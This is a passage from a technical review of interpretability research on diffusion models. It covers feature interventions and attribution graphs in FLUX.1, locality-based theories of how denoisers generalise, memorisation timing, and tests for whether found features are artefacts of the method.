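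The graph's advantage is clearer in the replications, which count only pictures that came out red without any edit. The AI model did all the labelling. On FLUX.1 dev, the graph's companions gave the requested colour in 81.9 per cent of cases, against 62.7 per cent for co-activation, and destroyed the object in 7.2 per cent, against 31.3 per cent. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, they gave the requested colour in 65.7 per cent, against 41.4 per cent, and destroyed the object in 33.3 per cent, against 57.6 per cent. The AI labeller is more lenient than the human one about partly recoloured objects, but it applied the same standard to every method. These results are better evidence than the original experiment that a graph contains useful information that co-activation misses, although the edits on Stable Diffusion 3.5 were imprecise, destroying a third of the objects.

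### Strong edits, disputed labels and missing cats

Multipliers as large as −80 might change a picture whichever feature they are applied to, so one experiment included a control. Mazur and colleagues traced a feature for reflections in block 12 back to a similar one in block 11. Suppressing the earlier feature removed or weakened the reflection in 44 of 85 pictures and left the water or mirror intact in 38 of those. Suppressing the later one did so in 48 pictures but left the surface intact in only 18. As the control, they suppressed two other block 11 features just as strongly, choosing ones that contributed about 1 per cent as much as the main feature. All 85 pictures stayed the same, so in this experiment a large multiplier was not enough by itself to change the picture.

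The measured effect of suppressing features can depend on who judges the pictures. For the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", the graph contained features that are active on related words such as "batter" and "glove" but not on "baseball bat" itself. Suppressing these turned the bat into a plain wooden stick. Annotators reported that the object kept its shape but lost its identity in 87.5 per cent of pictures across 16 prompts. The AI labeller reported this in only 37.5 per cent, because it still recognised a bat in many of the sticks. Both still found the effect more often than when the researchers suppressed the features for "baseball bat".

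Interventions based on the graphs also failed to control exactly how many objects FLUX.1 drew. When prompted for five objects, the model drew 5.31 on average. Amplifying the text features for "three", "four", "five" and "seven" gave averages of 4.33, 5.49, 6.44 and 8.05. Features for larger numbers always produced more objects, but amplifying "five" made the count less accurate. These features seem to encode relative quantity rather than an exact number.

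When asked for "a room without a cat", the model usually draws a cat. Mazur and colleagues found text features that are active on "without" and "empty", but amplifying them raised the share of pictures with no cat only from 8.75 to 12.5 per cent. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from all 80 pictures. They conclude that the text stream represents the negation correctly but that this information doesn't reach the image stream. The evidence supports only a weaker claim, because a feature that is active on "without" may register the word, or emptiness in general, without encoding that this room should contain no cat.

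### How much of FLUX.1 the graphs explain

Each graph explains the activation of one feature at one position and one denoising step. The quantity it breaks down is the feature's input before its threshold, minus a constant. For image features, earlier features in the pruned graph account for 46 per cent of this quantity, error terms for 30 per cent and the model's inputs for 12 per cent. The rest comes from small contributions that the method discards. For text features, earlier features account for 84 per cent.

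To test the graphs against the original model, the researchers disabled features one at a time and measured the effect on other features. The predicted and measured effects had an average rank correlation of 0.68 in graphs for image features and 0.55 in graphs for text features. Ameisen and colleagues reported 0.72 for a small language model in a similar test, so the method seems to have lost little accuracy when applied to images.

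The graphs cover only part of the network, because the transcoders model just the first 16 of FLUX.1's 57 blocks. They leave out the last three blocks that process text and image in separate streams, and all 38 blocks that process them together. After the red feature in block 10, the signal passes through more than 40 blocks before the denoiser produces its output. The interventions show that the feature affects the final picture, but the graph can't show how the rest of the network turns it into red paint on a sign.

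The graphs also don't connect one denoising step to the next, since each graph treats the partly denoised image as a fixed input. Because attention is frozen, they also can't show why a particular part of the image attended to a particular word.

This last gap matters for layout. In FLUX.1, strengthening the text features for "right" and weakening those for "left" moved a red object into the right half of the picture in 85 per cent of cases. But Mazur and colleagues found no clearly interpretable features for position in the image stream, so their graphs don't show how the word "left" affects where an object appears.

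### How a word becomes a place

Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained small models on a very simple task. Each prompt describes two coloured shapes and their arrangement, such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle", using three possible shapes, two colours and eight arrangements. The image tokens receive the prompt through cross-attention, and the researchers compared two ways of encoding it. One model received a fixed random vector for each word, plus a code for the word's position. The other used T5, a pretrained language model that mixes information from the whole sentence into each word's vector.

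In the model with random vectors, two attention heads did most of the work. One head, in layer 2, compares each image position with the word for the arrangement. Its score for position $p$ and relation word $r$ is

$\text{score}(p, r) = (W_q E_p) \cdot (W_k r)$

where $E_p$ is the code for the position and $W_q$ and $W_k$ are learned matrices. For "above", the score is highest at the top of the picture and falls smoothly towards the bottom. The head uses these scores to mark the positions where the object named first should go. A head in layer 4 then makes the marked positions draw on the word for that object's shape, such as "square".

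Cutting the layer 2 head off from the relation words lowered arrangement accuracy from 67 to 33 per cent, while doing the same to other heads had a negligible effect. Cutting the layer 4 head off from the shape words lowered shape accuracy from 90 to 76 per cent. In the most convincing test, which examined the connection between the two heads, the researchers gave the layer 4 head only the position codes and the layer 2 head's output. The layer 4 head attended to "square" from the marked positions, but showed no clear pattern without the marks. These findings come close to describing a complete circuit, since they cover what each part computes and how one part uses the other's output, including the attention pattern that attribution graphs leave out.

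The T5 model had learned a different mechanism. Masking the relation word hardly mattered, but masking the word for the second shape lowered the accuracy of the shapes and of the arrangement by 50 per cent, because T5 had already copied the arrangement into the vector for that shape. Wang and colleagues confirmed this by subtracting the vector's "lower left" component and adding three times the "lower right" component, which moved the object accordingly.

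The two models placed the shapes correctly about equally often, in 84.3 per cent of pictures with random vectors and 80.8 per cent with T5. When the researchers added "the" before the second object, the model with random vectors scored 86.2 per cent, but the T5 model fell to 49.8 per cent. The T5 model's mistakes were also lopsided, with the horizontal distance between the objects off by an average of about 34 pixels in a picture 128 pixels wide. The extra word had slightly changed the vector for the second shape, and the denoiser apparently processed the change as information about position.

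It's unclear how far this carries over to large models. FLUX.1 also uses T5, and the features for "left" that Mazur and colleagues found are active on the whole phrase "red house on the left", which fits the idea that T5 spreads information about the arrangement across several words. Wang and colleagues also examined PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained image generator. They found a few heads that seem to be associated with position, but the model reached nontrivial accuracy on only 8 of 30 object pairs, so it had little of the ability they wanted to explain.

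### An earlier claim to have found circuits

Wang and colleagues studied small models, but they could test each proposed part separately. Roy (2025) makes broader claims with weaker tests in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models*. He studied a U-Net with 262 million parameters on 2,000 artificial faces and 2,000 photographs of celebrities. He reports eight attention heads with distinct functions, such as detecting edges or analysing texture, and says that real faces require more complex circuits than artificial ones.

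The labels for the heads rest largely on entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention and can't distinguish edges from textures. At the noise level he reports in detail, the "edge" head scored 3.18 and the "texture" head 3.09, with uncertainties larger than the difference. The paper's abstract gives the texture head 4.16. The claim about real faces is also weakly supported. His complexity score was 8.4 per cent higher for photographs at one noise level and 6.8 per cent at another, but slightly lower at the other two.

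To test for causal effects, Roy removed groups of layers and measured how much the denoising error rose. The increases ranged from 23.5 to 153.8 per cent and were largest for the middle layers. Removing a large part of any network would probably make it worse, and he reports no comparison with random removals of the same size. The tests support the modest conclusion that the middle layers are important to this model. They don't show how one component connects to another, which is necessary to identify a circuit.

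### Retraining a language model to denoise text

Researchers can also study what diffusion does to a network by comparing the same network before and after it learns to denoise. This is possible with some masked diffusion models, which generate text by starting with blanks and filling them in over several steps, using the words on both sides. Developers sometimes make these models by retraining an ordinary language model. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two models made this way, Dream and DiffuLLaMA, with their original models, Qwen2.5 and LLaMA 2. All four have about 7 billion parameters.

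The researchers used four tasks. Two of them depend mainly on earlier text: choosing the right name in the sentence about John and Mary, and giving a year later than one already mentioned. The others depend on the whole sequence: filling a gap in the middle of a sentence, and Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers into a sum that reaches a target. For each model and task, they kept the 1,000 connections with the largest estimated effect on the answer. They then measured how many the two versions shared and where in the network the connections were concentrated:

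$\text{overlap} = \dfrac{\text{connections in both sets}}{\text{connections in either set}}, \qquad \text{depth} = \dfrac{\sum_l l \, A_l}{\sum_l A_l}$

Here $A_l$ is the total estimated effect in layer $l$, so the depth is an average layer number.

| Task | Overlap, Qwen2.5 and Dream | Depth, Qwen2.5 to Dream | Overlap, LLaMA 2 and DiffuLLaMA | Depth, LLaMA 2 to DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
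| Names | 0.193 | 17.5 to 20.4 | 0.088 | 18.2 to 19.8 |
| Later year | 0.290 | 18.7 to 14.4 | 0.054 | 17.3 to 11.7 |
| Countdown | 0.008 | 16.5 to 4.8 | 0.032 | 17.1 to 5.3 |
| Filling a gap | 0.225 | 13.7 to 3.8 | 0.018 | 13.1 to 3.9 |

An overlap of 0.193 means that about 324 of the 1,000 connections were shared, while 0.008 means about 16 were. In the names task, removing the shared connections cut accuracy to 28.1 per cent, whereas removing the same number of other connections, chosen at random, left it at 92.4 per cent.

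Kong and colleagues conclude that retraining keeps the old circuits where they still suit the task and reorganises them where the model has to consider the whole sequence. The Countdown results support this well. In both model pairs the circuit moved more than 11 layers earlier, and disabling the selected early components lowered accuracy from 91.2 to 35.2 per cent, while the control removals left it at 89.4 per cent. This test presumably used easier problems, because the two diffusion models scored only 47.7 and 32.2 per cent on the full task.

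The gap-filling task fits the conclusion less well. Qwen2.5 and Dream shared more connections on it than on the names task, whereas the conclusion predicts fewer. The depth figures are also inconsistent. Dream's circuit is at layer 3.8 in the main comparison but at about 10.6 in a separate check with different numbers of denoising steps. The second figure would mean a shift of only three layers, smaller than the shift for the later-year task, which supposedly needs little reorganisation.

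The circuits also cover only problems that both versions solved, about a fifth of the total for Countdown. Within those limits, the study offers some evidence that a diffusion model reuses many of the same parts from one step to the next. More than 70 per cent of the selected attention heads and feed-forward layers stayed the same between steps, while the connections between them varied more. If image models behave similarly, researchers might be able to identify the important components once and then trace how their connections change during generation.

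Retraining changed both the data and the objective, so the comparison can't show that diffusion moved the circuits. Training the original models further on the same data, but still to predict the next token, would help separate the effects of the data and the objective.

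## The case for explaining diffusion models by their data and training

Researchers who study circuits look for the parts of one trained network that produce a given effect. Others think the most general facts about diffusion models follow from the training objective, the training images and a few broad properties of the architecture, so explaining these facts doesn't require an inventory of internal parts. Their main example is the models' ability to make new images, which is puzzling because a network that met its training objective perfectly could only reproduce its training images.

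### Why a perfect denoiser can only copy

The estimate with the least squared error is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy input, each weighted by its probability. In training, the only clean images are the $N$ images $x^{(i)}$ in the training set, so the ideal denoiser has an exact formula:

$\hat{x}_0(x_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, x^{(i)}, \qquad w_i = \dfrac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_t - a_t x^{(i)} \rVert^2 / 2s_t^2\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(-\lVert x_t - a_t x^{(j)} \rVert^2 / 2s_t^2\right)}$

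The weights sum to one, training images closer to the noisy input get more weight, and the formula does not involve a network.

The smallest example is a training set of two images with one pixel each, −1 (black) and +1 (white). To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the noise is added without fading the image, so that $x = x_0 + se$. The two weights are then proportional to $e^{-x/s^2}$ and $e^{x/s^2}$, and the ideal denoiser is

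$\hat{x}_0 = \dfrac{e^{x/s^2} - e^{-x/s^2}}{e^{x/s^2} + e^{-x/s^2}} = \tanh(x/s^2)$

When the noise is heavy, the estimate is close to zero, the average of black and white. As $s$ shrinks, it approaches a step function, almost exactly +1 when $x$ is positive and −1 when $x$ is negative. The table shows a run that starts at 0.6 and halves the noise each time, which moves $x$ halfway towards the current estimate.

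| Noise $s$ | Current $x$ | Ideal estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

Removing the last of the noise leaves $x$ at 1, which is a training image. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes the process as positive feedback. The closer the sample gets to one training image, the more weight that image receives, which pulls the sample closer still. The same happens with real pictures, and it happens early in generation because training images are usually far apart.

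Real diffusion models sometimes copy their training data. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which Stable Diffusion and DALL·E did this. The ideal denoiser would only copy, so any originality must come from the ways trained networks fall short of it. The hard part is explaining why falling short produces sensible new pictures instead of rubbish.

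### How local denoising makes new images

Now suppose each image has two pixels and the training set contains two images, white-white (+1, +1) and black-black (−1, −1). The ideal denoiser gives both pixels the same estimate, $\tanh((x_1 + x_2)/s^2)$. If the starting noise is (0.6, −0.4), the sum is positive, so the run ends at white-white.

Suppose instead that the estimate for each pixel may not use the other pixel. The best denoiser under this restriction treats each pixel as a separate one-pixel image:

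$\hat{x}_0 = \left(\tanh(x_1/s^2), \ \tanh(x_2/s^2)\right)$

From the same starting noise, the first pixel now goes to +1 and the second to −1. The result, (+1, −1), is not in the training set. The starting noise makes each pixel positive or negative at random, so all four combinations are equally likely and half of the generated images are new. This denoiser ignores useful information, which makes it worse than the ideal one on the training objective but also lets it produce new images.

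Denoising each pixel of a larger picture on its own would produce random speckle, so Kamb and Ganguli let each pixel depend on a small patch around it. In their simplest example, the training set is one all-black and one all-white image, and the patches are three pixels wide. Each finished pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it, so the method can produce exponentially many pictures, all made of black and white regions.

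Kamb and Ganguli argue that convolutional networks are subject to two restrictions of this kind. The first is locality, which means each output pixel depends only on nearby input pixels. The second is equivariance, which means shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, because the network applies the same weights at every position. They worked out the best denoiser under each restriction.

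| Restriction | What the best denoiser generates |
|---|---|
| None | Training images |
| Equivariance only | Shifted copies of training images |
| Locality only | Mosaics of training patches, each in its original position |
| Both | Mosaics of training patches from any position |

With both restrictions, the estimate for pixel $p$ is

$\hat{x}_0(p) = \sum_{\varphi} w_{\varphi}(p) \, \varphi_{\text{centre}}$

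where $\varphi$ runs over every patch in the training set. The weights have the same form as before, except that they compare $\varphi$ with the noisy patch around $p$ instead of comparing whole images. In the finished picture, each pixel equals the centre of whichever training patch best matches its surroundings. The full theory also includes a correction for the edges of the image, where convolutional networks usually add a border of zeros that gives away a pixel's position.

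### Predicting individual pictures

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory by running the formula and a trained network from the same starting noise and comparing their pictures pixel by pixel. They used a U-Net without attention and a ResNet, a simpler convolutional network with eight layers. The training sets were handwritten digits (MNIST), clothes (FashionMNIST), photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR10) and faces (CelebA), all at 32 by 32 pixels or less. The table gives the median $r^2$ over 100 pictures, where 1 is a perfect match, with the figure for the ideal denoiser in brackets.

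| Training set | ResNet | U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.94 (0.61) | 0.89 (0.70) |
| FashionMNIST | 0.94 (0.68) | 0.93 (0.80) |
| CIFAR10 | 0.95 (0.42) | 0.90 (0.41) |
| CelebA | 0.96 (0.47) | 0.90 (0.55) |

Copying training images already scores 0.80 for the U-Net on the clothing images, so the theory's scores there are less impressive than they look. CIFAR10 is a better test because its pictures vary more, and there the theory scores more than twice as high as copying does. No account of circuits in a diffusion model comes close to predicting whole pictures this accurately.

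The theory needs one measurement from the trained network, the patch size at each noise level. Kamb and Ganguli found it by trying a range of sizes and keeping the one whose output best matched the network's. The patches start large and shrink to three pixels wide by the end. Kamb and Ganguli could not predict these sizes in advance, so the theory does not follow entirely from the data and the architecture, though the fitting uses only the network's outputs and not its internal activations.

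The match also depends on the number of denoising steps, and nobody has explained why. The scores in the table come from networks that took 150 steps, while the formula took 20. When the networks also took 20, the score on CIFAR10 fell from 0.95 to 0.90 for the ResNet and from 0.90 to 0.82 for the U-Net.

The formula also reproduces some of the networks' mistakes. The networks trained on images of clothes sometimes generated trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and the formula often produced the same faulty garment from the same noise. Late in generation, each patch is less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can become a leg without any information about how many legs there are elsewhere. This explains a whole class of errors without referring to any feature or neuron.

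On faces from CelebA, the ResNet's outputs fitted the theory with both restrictions, but the U-Net's fitted it better when patches had to keep their original positions. The U-Net can in principle use the whole picture, including the border, to work out where a pixel is, whereas each output pixel in the ResNet can depend on an area of at most 17 by 17 pixels. Kamb and Ganguli suggest that the U-Net learned to use position because eyes and mouths in CelebA are nearly always in the same place.

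### Where attention breaks the fit

Most current image generators use attention, which violates the assumption of locality. Kamb and Ganguli compared their theory with a publicly available U-Net with attention layers, trained on CIFAR10. The theory's median score fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal denoiser.

Some of the network's pictures were as incoherent as the formula's and closely resembled them. Others showed a recognisable object that bore little resemblance to the prediction. In the largest group, the network seemed to have turned the predicted mosaic into a coherent object, often by separating a foreground from the background and smoothing the rest. Locality therefore still explains a good deal of what this network produced, but it doesn't explain whether the picture shows a dog, which a user would notice first. Kamb and Ganguli leave a theory of how the network adds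 this coherence to future work.

### Transformers make the same errors

If locality came from convolutions, diffusion transformers should behave differently from U-Nets. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues, 2024) compared two U-Nets and two transformers, all trained on CIFAR10, with the ideal denoiser.

All four networks came close to the ideal denoiser when the noise was very heavy or very light. When the noise had a standard deviation of roughly 0.3 to 10, they departed from it substantially and in similar ways. Given the same noisy input, their pictures resembled one another more than they resembled the ideal estimate.

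The researchers then measured how strongly each input pixel affected a given output pixel. For one of the U-Nets, half of the total effect came from an area 13 pixels wide at a noise level of 30 and three pixels wide at 0.03. They report consistent results for the other networks.

Niedoba and colleagues suggest that local denoising approximates the ideal denoiser with little computation. When there is little noise, even a small patch is enough to identify its training image, so local and global estimates agree. When there is overwhelming noise, all the training images get nearly equal weight whether the denoiser compares patches or whole images. The difference matters only at intermediate noise levels, which are where the networks err.

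To test the idea, they built a denoiser with no neural network, which denoises many overlapping patches separately and averages the results. Its pictures had an average similarity of 0.55 to those the trained networks made from the same starting noise, as measured by a model that detects copied images. The ideal denoiser scored 0.34. A common threshold for calling one picture a copy of another is 0.6, so 0.55 is high, but the pictures had obvious flaws because small errors built up over the denoising steps. The patch shapes also came from the measured sensitivity of a trained U-Net, so the formula, like Kamb and Ganguli's theory, requires a measurement of how local a trained network is before it can imitate one.

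### Pixel correlations as a source of locality

Niedoba and colleagues showed that transformers are local too, but didn't say which property of the images makes them so. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that it is the correlation between pixels.

Their starting point is the best denoiser that is purely linear, known as the Wiener filter. It depends only on the average training image and on how pixels vary together. The method first finds the principal components of the data, which are uncorrelated patterns that together make up every image, ordered by how much they vary across the training set. It then shrinks each pattern according to its variance $\lambda^2$ compared with the noise:

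$\text{share kept} = \dfrac{\lambda^2}{\lambda^2 + s^2}$

Patterns that vary much more than the noise pass through almost unchanged, and weak ones mostly disappear.

Two pixels are again enough to show why this leads to locality. Suppose each has a variance of 1 and they have a correlation of 0.8. The principal components are "both brighter", with a variance of 1.8, and "one brighter, one darker", with a variance of 0.2. At a noise level of 1, the estimate for the first pixel is

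$\hat{x}_1 = 0.40 \, x_1 + 0.24 \, x_2$

so the neighbour counts for more than half as much as the pixel itself. At a noise level of 0.1, it is

$\hat{x}_1 = 0.97 \, x_1 + 0.02 \, x_2$

and the neighbour hardly matters. If the pixels were uncorrelated, the neighbour's coefficient would be zero at every noise level. In photographs, nearby pixels have the strongest correlations, so the relevant area is a spot around each pixel that shrinks as the noise falls. Kamb and Ganguli had to measure this shrinking in trained networks, whereas here it follows from the data.

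On CIFAR10, Lukoianov and colleagues found that a U-Net and a diffusion transformer had similar areas of sensitivity, and that both resembled the Wiener filter's. On a dataset of centred faces, the area for a pixel near one eye was not a simple spot, because pixels in the two eyes vary together.

In their best experiment, they added the letter W, in a random colour, to every image in CIFAR10 and trained a U-Net from scratch. The sensitive area normally shrinks to a spot at low noise levels, but in this network it took the shape of the W. Interventions on a finished network could not have shown that the training images had this effect.

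The experiment doesn't show that architecture is irrelevant, and Lukoianov and colleagues describe it only as secondary. The U-Net could learn the W because it can use the whole image. Kamb and Ganguli's ResNet could not have learned any pattern wider than 17 pixels, whatever the data contained. Architecture must also be part of the explanation for their result on faces, where two networks learned different rules from the same pictures.

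### How much the formulas explain

Lukoianov and colleagues replaced the measured patches in Kamb and Ganguli's formula with areas calculated from pixel correlations. They compared several formulas with one trained U-Net. The scores are $r^2$ averaged over 128 pictures and come from the September 2025 version of the paper. The last row compares the U-Net with a second one that differed only in its random starting weights.

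| Method | CIFAR10 | Faces (CelebA-HQ) | Digits (MNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal denoiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Kamb and Ganguli | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Niedoba and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Second trained U-Net | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The formula based on pixel correlations does best on all three sets. Lukoianov and colleagues also write that the Wiener filter beats all the earlier formulas, but on CIFAR10 it has a lower $r^2$ than the formula from Niedoba and colleagues, despite a smaller squared error.

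Kamb and Ganguli's theory scores 0.30 on CIFAR10 here, compared with 0.90 for a U-Net in their own tests. Several differences between the tests could contribute to this gap. Kamb and Ganguli told both their CIFAR10 networks and the formula which class of object to draw. They also left out normalisation layers, because these can carry information across the whole image, while Lukoianov and colleagues used a standard U-Net and report removing only the attention. One team reports medians and the other averages, and they may have calculated $r^2$ differently. Even so, a gap this large suggests that the very high scores depend on networks designed to suit the theory.

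In the last row, two U-Nets with different starting weights agree almost perfectly on digits, so nearly everything about those pictures follows from the data, the architecture and the training procedure. The best formula reaches only about half that level of agreement. It uses correlations between pairs of pixels and assumes that the sensitive area is the same for every input, and neither seems well suited to strokes that can curve in many ways. This gap is a limit of the present formulas, not of the general view. If anything, the agreement between the two networks supports that view, because it means that random differences between training runs have little effect on the images.

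### Separate training sets and the same picture

Niedoba and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Zhang and others in which diffusion models with different architectures and training settings produced nearly identical pictures from the same noise. Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained networks on sets of images with no pictures in common. When the sets were large enough, the networks still produced nearly the same new picture from the same noise. That picture can't be a copy, since no training image belonged to both sets. This result became one of the main reasons for thinking that diffusion models learn a distribution rather than a list of examples.

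Kadkhodaie and colleagues attributed this to how convolutional networks represent images, using wave-like patterns that adapt to each image's edges and regions. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) found further evidence for such patterns in convolutional networks but reported that transformers do not appear to favour them. Similar behaviour in transformers must then have another source, plausibly pixel correlations.

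Knowing that two models' outputs agree isn't enough to know how either model works inside. The small models that learned to place coloured shapes did so about equally well but used quite different mechanisms, which became obvious only when the researchers changed the wording of the prompt.

### Training stops before the copying starts

Bonnaire and colleagues argue that networks also fall short of the ideal denoiser because developers stop training them long before they could reach it. They trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale pictures of faces and checked the generated pictures for memorisation during training. They counted a picture as memorised if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

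With about 4 million weights, the network produced good pictures after roughly 100,000 training steps, however many images it had learned from. Copying began later, and the delay grew in proportion to the size of the training set:

$\text{steps before copying} \approx 300 \times \text{number of training images}$

With 1,000 training images, copying would begin after about 300,000 steps, and with 10,000 images, after about 3 million. Before copying begins, there is a period when the network generates new faces of good quality. Wider networks reached both the start of this period and the start of copying sooner, but the ratio between the two times stayed about the same.

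Copying started later with more training images even when Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set in every step, so that every image appeared equally often in all the runs. This rules out the explanation that copying was delayed because networks with more images were trained on each one less often.

They think the cause is the shape of the function the network has to learn. In the one-pixel example, at a noise level of 0.1, the ideal denoiser $\tanh(x/s^2)$ jumps from −0.96 to +0.96 as $x$ goes from −0.02 to 0.02. With thousands of training images, the ideal denoiser has many such jumps, one wherever the nearest training image changes. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first and abrupt changes much later. The smooth part is nearly the same for any large sample of faces, while the jumps depend on exactly which faces are in the sample. Bonnaire and colleagues derived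 the same two timescales mathematically for a simplified model, so the timescales are less likely to be peculiar to one U-Net.

Bonnaire and colleagues' U-Net eventually learned to copy whole faces, so its convolutions did not prevent copying. The locality that Kamb and Ganguli found may therefore be how a U-Net behaves for a long stretch of training rather than a permanent limit. They trained for 300 passes through the data, which is about 117,000 steps for the 50,000 images in CIFAR10. If the same rule applied, copying would start only after about 15 million steps. This estimate is very rough because the two teams used different training algorithms, but Kamb and Ganguli probably stopped training long before that point.

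Architecture can still matter by limiting what a network can memorise. Above a certain number of training images, which depends on the network and the data, the network has too few weights to represent all the jumps and will not memorise the images however long it trains. Kamb and Ganguli's restrictions, pixel correlations and early stopping are largely compatible, because early stopping explains why the network does not reach the ideal denoiser and the other two describe what it computes instead.

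### Large models that follow prompts

None of these theories yet predicts the individual outputs of a large text-to-image model. Lukoianov and colleagues leave conditional generation and more complex architectures to future work. Kamb and Ganguli's CIFAR10 networks were conditioned only on one of ten class labels, and the label only determines which training images the formula uses. A text prompt such as "a white stop sign" may match no training image.

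Some results do apply to larger models. According to Kempner Institute's *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models and its Application in Analytical Teleportation*, a linear theory explains why Stable Diffusion's paths from noise to picture lie close to a flat surface, often with only two dimensions, inside a space of thousands. The theory also relates features of the finished picture to slight traces in the starting noise. It describes the overall shape of the process but doesn't predict, for example, whether a sign in the picture will be red.

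Work on broader theories continues. In the conference talk *Analytic Theories of Creativity and Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Kamb described extensions meant to help the theory cover more powerful models, and said that the existing theory also predicts the outputs of such models early in their training. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) still asks whether a universal theory of how these models recombine their training data is possible. No equivalent of Kamb and Ganguli's formula seems to exist yet for a text-conditioned transformer.

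### What reverse engineers reply

Researchers who study circuits can accept almost all of this and still object that it leaves out what they want to know. The accurate theories cover small models that make tiny pictures from a class label or no prompt at all. People mostly use large transformers that follow text, and the routes information takes inside them are the hardest to guess from the outside. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* concludes that researchers still poorly understand how diffusion transformers read, route and transform information during generation.

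Even where a formula predicts the picture, the network can't be carrying out the formula literally. The CIFAR10 training images contain about 150 million numbers, and Kamb and Ganguli's formula uses the relevant ones at every step. The six middle layers of their ResNet have about 3.5 million weights, far too few to store all those images. The network must reach similar results by some more compact method, which the formula doesn't describe. Kamb and Ganguli nevertheless call their theory mechanistically interpretable. Whether that term fits an account that doesn't describe the network's internal parts depends partly on what counts as a mechanism.

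The objection matters most for particular errors. The theory does explain the three-legged trousers, because the mistake follows from locality and every network with the same locality should tend to make it. For the red stop sign, statistics about the training images might well predict that a model will often ignore the word "white", but not which internal mechanism is responsible. A developer would need to know the mechanism to correct the model without retraining it.

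The formulas have a practical advantage because they connect each part of a picture to particular training images. Niedoba and colleagues suggest using the patch weights to identify the images that influenced a given output, which could matter in copyright disputes. An attribution graph can't do this because it doesn't include the training set. However, the weights describe the formula, and a trained network may have depended on different images. Checking whether it depended on the identified images would require retraining it without them.

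## The case that features and circuits may be artefacts of the method

Kamb and Ganguli's formula predicts the images a network generates without describing how the network makes them. Some researchers suspect that many published features and circuits have a similar weakness. These explanations fit the measurements, but other explanations would too, and some methods produce an explanation even when there is nothing to find.

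Sceptics compare this with a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran the standard analysis of the time. The analysis falsely identified parts of the salmon's brain as responding to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many points without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks produces similar false findings, and that their main causes are harder to fix than the one in the salmon study.

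### Readable features in random networks

An untrained network is the closest equivalent to a dead salmon. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. They trained sparse autoencoders on the trained models, on untrained versions of the same models, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread.

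The researchers then automatically scored 100 features from each autoencoder. As in OpenAI's 2023 project on the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a large language model wrote a description of each feature from passages that activated it. The model then received passages with some tokens marked and used only the description to judge whether the marked tokens activated the feature. A score of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

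For the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the random ones overlapped. The autoencoders often reconstructed the activations about equally well too. In the smallest models, the random versions did worse than the trained ones. This fits an earlier study by Bricken and others, in which the scores clearly distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

To check that the scores could be low, Heap and colleagues also ran the trained model with fresh noise in place of each token's vector, so that the same word had a different vector every time it appeared. The scores fell almost to chance. This suggests why the random networks had scored so well. A random network still gives the word "papers" a similar vector each time, and an autoencoder can pick that up. In the largest model before any training, one feature was active on "papers" whether the text concerned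 sandpaper, essays or a driver's documents. The feature exists, and the automatic description correctly named the word, but the feature did not come from training.

Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, whereas in random models they still responded to only one or a few. Some features of the trained model responded to many tokens and were still easy to describe, but in the random models, features that responded to more tokens usually had worse descriptions.

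The researchers conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned, and they recommend reporting the score for a random network next to it. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. Their result also has little bearing on interventions. When suppressing the features for "cat" removes the cat from a picture, this is evidence that a random network could not provide, because a random network can't draw a cat.

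### Turning the comparison into a test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a significance test based on the same idea. The researcher picks a score, such as a probe's accuracy, and computes it for the trained network and for $B$ random versions of it. The random versions are the null model, which shows what the method reports when the mechanism in question is absent. Then

$p = \dfrac{1 + \text{number of random versions that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$

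With 20 random versions, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies the test to BERT, an older language model from Google, using 100 random versions. Probes that predicted whether a film review was positive or negative did much better than guessing at every layer, but not significantly better than probes on the random versions at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, but much of it is already available in the vectors for individual words, so a probe's success in those layers is weak evidence of what the network computes.

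Some published results already include a comparison like this. For example, Chen and colleagues' probes for objects in Stable Diffusion did far better than probes on a randomised copy of the network.

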